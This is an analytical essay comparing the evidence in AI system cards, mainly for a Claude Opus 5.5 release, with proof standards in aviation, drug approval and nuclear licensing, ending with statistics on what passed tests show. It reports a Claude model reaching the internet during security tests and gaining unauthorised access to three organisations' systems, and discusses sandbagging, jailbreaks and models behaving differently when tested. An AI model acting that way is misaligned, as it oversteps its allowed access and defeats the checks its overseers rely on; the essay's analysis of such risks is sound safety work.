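# Evidence for AI safety claims and the reporting rules of aviation, medicine and nuclear engineering

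## Safety claims about AI and the documents that carry them

A safety claim about an AI system is a statement that the system, in a given use, carries no more than some stated or implied level of risk. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make such claims whenever they release a model. With each model, they usually publish a document describing the safety tests they ran and what they conclude from them. Most call this document a system card, though some call it a model card or model report. The broader term "evaluation report" also covers documents published by outside testers.

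Readers of a document that makes a safety claim about AI need to know whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim and whether the document contains the evidence that matters. The same questions arose much earlier in aviation, medicine and nuclear engineering, which now have rules on how much proof a manufacturer must provide and what information it must hand over. Those rules are the obvious comparison for AI, although airliners and language models differ in important ways.

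In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totalling roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each, the length of a short book.

### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, on 22 September 2026. Its card is based on a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Anthropic describes it as voluntary. Such frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer is supposed to apply stronger safeguards.

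Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 presents three main conclusions under the policy, one on biological and chemical weapons, one on AI research, and one on misalignment.

The weapons conclusion uses two thresholds, which Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier with two levels of safeguards. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and releases it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

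Its reason for the CB-2 half is largely a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across the tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it. The judgement therefore relies on the earlier one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of that earlier judgement depends on red-teaming, in which people play the attacker. Both experts and non-experts had found the model short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of, an RNA sequence design task, came from a May 2026 card.

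The judgement may still be right, and human experts may well be the best people to decide whether a machine could substitute for a rare specialist. But "not CB-2" here means roughly that the model is not much better than one that human testers found inadequate. A series of such comparisons can miss a large total change made up of many modest ones unless someone periodically takes a fresh measurement.

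The conclusion about AI research matters because a model able to do its maker's research could speed up development faster than anyone could check the results. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 remains far from substituting for its scientists and engineers, and that internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. It adds that findings from external testing were "consistent with this determination".

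That testing came from METR, an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests a model or reviews a developer's argument about it without having built the model. METR was unpaid, had access to Opus 5.5 over ten business days, and used five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR says that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that its summary does not assess the model's alignment. The wording "consistent with" is therefore accurate, but it is a much weaker claim than "confirmed by".

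Misalignment is the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Here Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low and refers readers to its August *Risk Report* (2026) for the argument. That argument consists of eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. The last is that the company's list of threats is sufficient. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the claims are weaker. For example, if pervasive misalignment did exist unnoticed, it thinks catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

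The Risk Report covers the period to 15 July, and Opus 5.5 came out in late September. The rating therefore applies to the new model only if we assume that nothing relevant has changed since 15 July.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also reviewed this argument for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the text of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in the process. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators.

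Anthropic wrote the policy, set the thresholds, judges the results and makes the decision. It also ran most of the tests for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, and says that outside evaluators' input "contributes" to its risk determinations and launch decisions. Anthropic is not unusual in keeping some control over what evaluators publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* presents such partnerships partly as pilots for third-party evaluation, which seems the right way to regard them.

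### Four kinds of claim

The Opus 5.5 card mixes claims that need quite different support. It helps to give each a name.

A *rule-out claim* is a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Examples are "Not CB-2" and the claim about replacing researchers. Such a claim depends above all on good elicitation, the effort made in a test to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked badly, allowed too little time, or left out a tool that a determined user would add. Testers therefore often work with a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and does not refuse. They also need to check that the model is not deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers with ten business days of access may miss abilities that the people of concern, who will have months, could bring out.

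How a developer treats an awkward result also matters. In a test of planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because models now appear to score too near the top of the test for it to distinguish between them, and because the campaign's targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sound, but they would apply equally to a reassuring score on the same test.

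A *safeguard claim* is a claim that a model has a harmful ability but that safeguards prevent the harm. This is Anthropic's position on CB-1. Such a claim needs evidence from skilled people who try to break the safeguards and report how far they got. It also needs evidence that the safeguards are switched on wherever the model runs. Anthropic writes that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model past its protections) for the model's cyber safeguards. How reassuring this is depends on who looked and for how long.

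*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from the August Risk Report. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automatic filters, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had another model read every human message from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. The gap may therefore have done little damage, but expert attacks on the classifiers would not have revealed it, because nothing was wrong with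 the classifiers themselves.

A *reliability claim* is a claim that a model, left to work, will do as its developer intends. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports that the model achieved the best scores to date on an automated audit of its behaviour across thousands of simulated scenarios. Applying that result to real use requires reason to think that the scenarios resemble the work people will give the model, and that the model does not behave better when it recognises a test. It also requires a record of what happens outside the simulations.

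Events in summer 2026 show how much that record can matter. On 24 July, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it had assessed its most capable general-access model as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. By mid-August, Anthropic had raised the risk rating from very low to low, a change it attributes to increased uncertainty after recent incident disclosures.

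The last claim is the *acceptability claim*, that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Every release implies this claim, even if the developer doesn't write it down. Supporting it requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the remaining harm is with safeguards in place, and a limit on how much risk is tolerable. Tests can inform the estimate, but the limit is a value judgement that someone has to make and defend to the people who bear the risk. Calling the risk "low" does not specify how large it is or who agreed to it.

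Acceptability claims seem to be growing more common relative to rule-out claims. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic card, the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. That may be more honest, given how many tests have become too easy for the models. But an overall assessment is harder for an outsider to refute, since no single result contradicts a rating of "low" risk. Engineers in other fields set out the whole chain from evidence to acceptability in a structured argument called a safety case.

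### Who reads these documents

Regulators read these documents to see whether a developer has met its obligations. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, and it tests its models under both that framework and its voluntary policy. Lawmakers use the same material to decide what to regulate. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's HAI institute, warns that companies test narrow tasks and then claim broad abilities, and that such claims already shape regulation, investment and deployment. It recommends asking exactly what the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. The guide focuses on claims about ability, but the same questions apply equally well to claims about safety.

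Business customers decide whether to build on a model and what controls to put around it. Many will read only the launch page or the short summaries that Anthropic publishes beside its cards. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, writes from roughly this position. He finds the Opus 5.5 launch page clear, specific and not dishonest, but objects that nobody outside the company can check it.

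Researchers want to compare models, but Campsie and colleagues found this difficult because developers run different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings. Courts usually read the documents after someone has been hurt, to establish what a company knew and what it told people.

### Weak evidence and missing evidence

Suppose a company releases a chatbot named Heron and publishes a short report, containing only true statements, on whether it would help a poisoner. The company writes that Heron refused all 200 requests for such help in its standard test. It omits a second test, in which testers spread the request over a long conversation and Heron gave the help in 31 of 50 attempts. The company also writes that an outside laboratory tested Heron before release, but not that the laboratory tested only its ability to program. Finally, it writes that it knows of no customer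 who has used Heron to harm anyone, without mentioning that Heron has no customers yet.

That is a failure of omission. The evidence existed, it would have changed a reader's mind, and the report left it out.

Now suppose the company never ran the second test and publishes everything it has. The evidence is still too weak for the claim, because 200 one-off requests reveal little about what happens when a poisoner keeps asking. The company could fix an omission by publishing results it already has, but to fix this weakness it must run the long conversations, and the results may be unfavorable.

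An omission can be acceptable if the document discloses and explains it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model that supports biological research, gives no test results for abilities outside biology. OpenAI explains that the model performs comparably in those areas to GPT-5.5, from which it was trained. A reader can therefore see the gap and decide whether the reason is good enough, whereas with Heron the reader doesn't know there is a gap.

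Some cases are hard to classify as either weakness or omission. Anthropic found its three security incidents by going back through transcripts of its own tests, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar break-out. Because the logging was off, it could find the dangerous contractor exchanges only by searching raw transcripts. In both cases the company had the evidence in its records before anyone there had read it for this purpose. A rule against concealing known facts would probably not have applied to either case, which is an argument for also requiring developers to search their records.

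## How much proof three older fields require, and whether AI should meet it

Whether evidence is too weak depends on how much the claim needs, and AI developers rarely decide how much that is. Regulators of airliners, medicines and nuclear reactors had to decide this before they could approve anything, and their standards are specific enough to compare.

### Airliners

Section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers the systems of large US airliners. It requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and that no single fault can cause one. It allows less serious failures to happen more often. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply, gives the numerical limits.

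| Severity | Typical effect | Legal term | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A little more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
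| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

The one-in-a-billion figure has a rough origin. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde reckoned that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that about a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. System faults should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to suffer a catastrophic system failure. They divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

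The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have done well in service. It also says that the values are not goals for the accident rate.

No manufacturer can fly a billion hours before certification, so engineers estimate the rate by analysis. They work out which combinations of faults would cause the disaster, then combine the known failure rates of the parts. Suppose a hidden fault is present at most one thousandth of the time, and disaster also needs a second fault that occurs once in a million flight hours. Multiplying the two gives at most one disaster per billion flight hours.

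The multiplication is only valid if the faults are independent, so the FAA wants separate studies of whether a fire, a burst tyre or a shared design error could cause both faults at once. It also says that a calculation alone is generally not enough, and that meeting the numerical target doesn't help if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that last amended section 25.1309, tightened the treatment of hidden faults. The old rules had allowed the agency to certify an aircraft in which a hidden fault and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. The method also depends on engineers classifying the severity of each failure correctly, which went badly wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX.

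This arithmetic doesn't work for software, which fails because of design mistakes rather than wear. A mistake causes trouble whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. There is no agreed way to calculate the failure rate of design errors, according to *Introduction to DO-178C* by Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for testing aviation software. Testing every possible state of a complex system is usually infeasible too.

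Aviation regulators therefore look at how the manufacturer made the software. The industry standard is DO-178C, which the FAA's *AC 20 115D* recognises. It sets out objectives for each stage of the work, activities for meeting them, and the evidence that shows a company has met them. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that the standard has five levels, based on what would happen if the software failed. Level A, where failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, while level D has 26. Someone other than the developer must check many of the level A objectives. Engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At level A they must also show that every condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself.

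This evidence gives a regulator grounds for confidence, but not a failure rate. Aviation gave up decades ago on showing that software, the part of an airliner that most resembles an AI system, meets a numerical target for failures.

### Medicines

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded by passing the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which require "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. If a company doesn't supply it, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse the application.

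The FDA traditionally read the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials. By convention, each trial has to show a benefit that a worthless drug would match or exceed by luck no more than 2.5% of the time (a one-sided significance level of 0.025). The chance that a worthless drug passes two independent trials by luck is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

The chance that a worthless drug passes its trials differs from the chance that an approved drug is worthless, which also depends on how many worthless drugs enter trials. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter trials, 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 worthless ones pass, so a fifth of the successes are false. With two trials, 81 working drugs pass and, on average, fewer than one worthless drug does. The second trial removes nearly all the false successes,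 but it also rejects nine working drugs and takes more time and money.

The calculation also assumes that the company ran only two trials. If it ran five trials of a worthless drug and submitted the best two, the chance that both succeeded would be about 1 in 170, which is one reason for registering trials in advance.

One very large trial could match the 1 in 1,600 by meeting a stricter threshold. But it would protect less well against a mistake built into the trial, such as a poor choice of patients, because no separate team would repeat the work. Still, the FDA has long accepted one trial in some circumstances, typically when a large trial at many hospitals convincingly reduces deaths and giving more patients a placebo would be unethical. In 1997 Congress wrote into the statute that one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence" can be enough.

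In February 2026, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, two senior FDA officials, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the agency's default rather than an exception. The statutory words "substantial evidence" did not change. Anyone who wants AI companies to meet "the FDA standard" therefore has to say whether they mean the standard before or after this change.

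### Nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide what is adequate. Licensing begins with design-basis analysis. For each accident on a set list, such as a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water, the designer assumes that a safety component also fails and calculates whether the plant stays within fixed limits. After a pipe break, for example, the metal tubes around the fuel must not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

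This method doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely the accident is, but the list of accidents can be incomplete. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with fairly ordinary faults, including a valve that stuck open, and became serious because operators misunderstood what was happening.

Probabilistic risk assessment has a wider scope. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and trace what follows if each safety system works or fails. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and the backup generators and the remaining cooling both fail in one of every 1,000 such losses, the sequence has a frequency of one in 20,000 per year. The core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in a damaged core.

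In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals for nuclear plants. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The added risk of dying from cancer should likewise be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes. These risks are hard to calculate, so the NRC also uses a simpler benchmark of about one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The goals are policy, and a plant that misses one is not automatically illegal.

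Nuclear engineering's figure of one in 10,000 looks lax beside aviation's one in a billion, but the first is per reactor per year and the second is per flight hour. An airliner may fly 3,000 hours a year. The original British allowance for all its systems together was one severe accident in ten million hours, which comes to about 3 in 10,000 per aircraft per year. The two fields' standards are therefore much closer than the headline figures suggest, although a crash usually kills people and core damage may not.

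The historical record is a useful check on such numbers. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Four of the five were outside the NRC's jurisdiction, and the Chernobyl design would not have got an American licence. Even so, a calculated frequency accounts only for the events the analysts thought of.

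Britain also requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the court had already interpreted that phrase to mean that an operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. British regulators have treated a risk of death to a member of the public above about 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable, but an operator below that limit must still make cheap improvements. In a prosecution, the operator must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

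### What the rules have in common

In each field the applicant has to prove its case. An aircraft manufacturer must show the FAA that its design complies, a drug company must submit trial results to the FDA, and the NRC's procedural rules place the burden of proof on the licence applicant. If nobody knows whether the product is safe, the regulator does not approve it. An American AI developer needs no regulator's approval to release a model, so it can release one even if nobody knows whether it is safe.

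The amount of proof required also rises with the possible harm. This is clearest in aviation, where each step up in severity cuts the allowed probability of a failure a hundredfold. Medicine is less consistent. The FDA wants more safety data where a drug might do more damage, but it accepts weaker evidence of benefit for patients who are dying and have no alternative. It weighs the harm a drug might do against the harm of going without it, which matters for the argument about delay.

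The older fields also set the pass mark before they see the result. Engineers classify early in the design how severe a failure would be, and the temperature limit for nuclear fuel stays the same even when a calculation comes out slightly above it. AI developers also set thresholds in advance, but they judge their own results.

A developer or regulator could copy these features without adopting any particular number. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from treating the features and the numbers as inseparable.

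### The case for a comparable bar

Some AI safety researchers have proposed shifting the burden of proof to developers. At present, an outside auditor has to find evidence that a model is dangerous. Under the proposal, the developer would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the model is safe. The developer is in the best position to do this because it has the model, the records and the money, and it decides which tests to run.

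Critics reply that requiring developers to prove an advanced model safe "beyond reasonable doubt" amounts to a ban, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like. The objection is fair as to the wording, since "beyond reasonable doubt" is the standard for criminal convictions and none of the older fields uses it. The FDA asks whether experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that a drug works. The FAA wants convincing evidence, with room for engineering judgement. The proposal as worded is therefore stricter than the rules it is based on. But who must prove safety and how much proof they need are separate choices, so a regulator could put the burden on developers while requiring much less than certainty.

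Critics also expect the rule to become mere paperwork. A company might file six thousand pages that only a firm with a large compliance department could produce, or prove something narrow and irrelevant, such as that its model never outputs a particular slur. Nuclear history supports this worry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. The paper still favours much more documentation for AI, and argues that aviation's requirements helped innovation by making legal liability more predictable. The claim about aviation is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence for it.

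David Robinson came to a similar position from inside a developer. He left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained his reasons in *The Atlantic*. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, an AFP news story, reports that he oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's safety framework. He argues that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, but that some errors are inevitable and their consequences grow as the models become more capable. Laboratories should therefore, he says, work like nuclear plants or airlines, with layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

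Robinson is a strong witness on how much care went into the work, but a weaker one on whether reactor methods would suit a language model. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, which discusses a later interview with him, points out that he is neither a data scientist nor a programmer. He wants government regulation, but The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he does not think new rules are enough and also calls for a new science of controlling AI agents. This qualifies "other people do", since other people know how to run a cautious organisation but not how to make a model do what its developer intends.

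His remedy also relies mostly on redundancy, but a single cause can disable several backups at once, as nuclear engineers learned in 1975. A worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to some insulation. The fire spread along the cables and disabled several emergency cooling systems that were supposed to back one another up. An AI developer might have a model refuse dangerous requests, a filter check its answers and another model watch for misconduct. If all three miss the same problems, they may protect little better than one would. A developer who counts them as three layers of protection should have to show that they fail for different reasons.

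OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Constantin writes that in the same week the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its internal safety tests. So a developer can set a safety standard and halt a launch when a model doesn't meet it. But OpenAI set that standard itself and could have launched anyway. Nothing in Robinson's account suggests that developers would always keep to a voluntary standard under commercial competition.

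### The cost of delay

The FDA is also the favourite example of people who oppose a high standard of proof. Its officials have a reason to be too cautious, because approving a harmful drug causes a scandal, while the patients who die waiting for a good one are much harder to identify. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments. More recently, critics have complained that the United States authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine nine days after Britain.

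The fall in new drugs does not show how many useful ones patients lost. Some of the decline began before the 1962 amendments, which were meant to keep out drugs that don't work. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products from before the amendments, it judged more than 1,000 ineffective. The agency is not always strict. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against the view of its outside advisers, and the manufacturer later abandoned the drug. The record is better evidence that the FDA makes harmful mistakes in both directions than that a high bar does more harm than good.

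An AI regulator would face the same complaints as the FDA, because a model it delays may be one that would have helped researchers find a treatment. Excess caution about aircraft mostly makes tickets more expensive, which passengers tolerate. Some people who want more scrutiny of AI prefer to cite aviation, which has a better reputation, but I think that comparison avoids the problem of delayed benefits.

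A patient who takes a risky drug might also be cured by it, but people killed by an engineered virus would not have agreed to the risk, and many would never have used the model. The harm caused by delay is therefore a good argument against requiring two large trials of an AI tutor, but a much weaker argument against requiring that much proof where the danger is a weapon or a loss of control.

A month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster enough that the average harm avoided exceeds the benefits lost that month. People disagree widely about how likely disaster is. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI safety institute, puts the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, according to The News International. Someone who puts it near zero will think almost no delay is worthwhile. No rule of evidence can settle that disagreement,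 but a rule can make the developer say what the delay would be for.

A strict rule could also slow careful developers and let a careless one get ahead. Drug companies face less of this problem because any company selling in the United States has to pass the same test. A rule for AI could likewise set one test for all products sold there, but it would not reach a foreign developer that sells nothing in the country. If the rule applied only to sales, it would also miss a company using a powerful model privately for its own research.

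### Learning from release

*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes a different case made by OpenAI. The company used to expect very capable AI to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, earlier systems are only practice, and developers will treat them with more caution than their abilities justify. OpenAI says it made this mistake with GPT-2, an early language model that it initially withheld for fear of misuse. It now expects steady progress, with developers learning from each system how to make the next one safe. It argues that releasing models gradually shows how people misuse them and gives society time to adjust.

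No laboratory test would have predicted everything that hundreds of millions of people do with a chatbot. The older fields also learn from use. The FAA justifies its probability figures by their record in service, and the FDA monitors drugs after approval. But these fields learn from products that have already passed a test, and regulators can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug.

Gradual release works when early failures are small, visible and reversible. A rude or inaccurate answer meets all three conditions, but help with a biological weapon may meet none. A developer also cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them. The argument for gradual release also assumes that the next model will resemble the current one closely enough for the same lessons to apply. Robinson adds that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested and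 may behave differently in real use. If he is right, a period without incidents after release is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The escapes of summer 2026 are a further problem for both sides. They happened during testing, so neither gradual release nor approval at release would have prevented them. In medicine, a company must submit its plans to the FDA before it gives an experimental drug to the first human volunteer, and the agency can stop the trial. The corresponding rule for AI would cover risky tests and internal use, which the usual comparison with drug approval leaves out.

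### No agreed model of failure

An aircraft engineer can estimate how likely a system is to fail from the failure rates of parts such as valves and wires, but an AI developer can't divide a language model into parts with known rates of misbehaviour. There is also no agreed unit for measuring the model's overall rate. A rate per flight hour makes sense for aircraft because risk accumulates as they fly. For AI, the unit might be a conversation, a day of unsupervised work or the whole life of a model. An average rate also becomes irrelevant when an attacker needs to succeed only once and keeps trying.

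A one-in-a-billion standard isn't workable for AI yet, because any figure a developer produced would be mostly made up, but a demanding standard of another kind is still possible. Aviation never had a failure rate for software either. Nuclear regulators relied on listed accidents and fixed limits to license reactors for years before the first full probabilistic study appeared in 1975.

DO-178C itself would transfer badly to language models. It requires developers to write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so it can't be traced to particular lines of code, and no one can write a complete list of what the model should do in every conversation. Developers could follow the standard for the ordinary software around the model, such as the filters, access controls and logs. This seems worth doing, given that Anthropic's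 biological filters stayed off on contractor platforms for nearly a year.

The FAA's treatment of emergency exits and lighting is a more useful precedent. So many things can lead to an evacuation that the agency could not define scenarios for calculating the probability of failure. It exempted this equipment from the probability rule and instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. An AI regulator could similarly require more than one safeguard against AI helping a user cause a catastrophe, name the attacks that the safeguards must withstand, and set the passing result in advance.

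Such requirements could be strict, and a developer could know whether it had met them. They would still leave some risk that nobody can measure, especially from a model that behaves well only while someone is checking. For the most dangerous systems, somebody then has to decide whether to wait or accept that risk. In aviation, medicine and nuclear power, a public authority makes that decision, while in AI it is still mostly the company that built the model.

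## What a run of passed tests can show

A pass mark for an AI model must specify a number of tests, which limits what the developer can claim afterwards. Heron, the invented chatbot, refused all 200 requests to help a poisoner. It may never fail on such requests, but a chatbot that fails on an average of one in 100 would also refuse all 200 about 13% of the time.

A short calculation gives the limit. Suppose the model fails each test with the same probability p, and the result of one test has no bearing on the next. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians working at 95% confidence discard every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is

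p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is very close to 3/n once n reaches a few dozen, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For Heron it is 1.5%.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day at that rate, in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
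| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The last column assumes that the test prompts resemble ordinary conversations. If all 1,000 prompts ask for something dangerous, the 0.3% applies only to dangerous requests. If one in every 10,000 conversations contains such a request, the ceiling is 30 failures a day instead of 300,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rate by traffic, but only as a first approximation, because the calculation leaves out attackers and failures that come in groups. The paper repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest adds gibberish and anything else that isn't a refusal.

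These rates are ceilings, and the true rate may be far lower. But a model that fails once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and it would then fail in 10,000 of 100 million daily conversations. One failure in n tests raises the ceiling from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a tester who sees one needs about 1,600 tests in all, instead of 1,000, to claim a ceiling of 0.3%. As with drug trials, the calculation also assumes that the developer reports every run.

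### Failure rates too low to test

For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the formula requires about three billion hours without a failure, which would take one copy of the system 342,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA by calculating how long a tester would wait, on average, to see a single failure. For a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the wait would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure would not be enough to estimate the failure rate well.

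Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't shorten the wait enough, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing the first six bugs brought the failure rate below one in 1,000 inputs. If the trend continued, meeting the target would require removing 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

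*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one. An AI developer who retrains a model after each successful attack faces both problems.

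Their other result, which does not depend on the 95% convention, is that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run as long again without failing. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, that person must first watch a billion failure-free hours. A good record with earlier products is a weak basis for a claim about rare disasters. After ten successes out of ten, the same reasoning puts the chance that the eleventh product succeeds at 11 in 12.

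Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never allowed a designer to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Checking that figure takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and other protective equipment has to provide any additional safety.

AI has one advantage here. Butler and Finelli found that engineers can test for very low failure rates when a system receives few inputs in real use and each test is quick. Testers can also run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once. With 10,000 one-minute conversations running at a time, they would finish 300 million in about three weeks. A person or an automated grader then has to judge every answer. A grader that overlooks half the failures doubles the ceiling on the failure rate. If it never recognises a particular kind of failure, the tests can't set a ceiling on how often that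 kind occurs.

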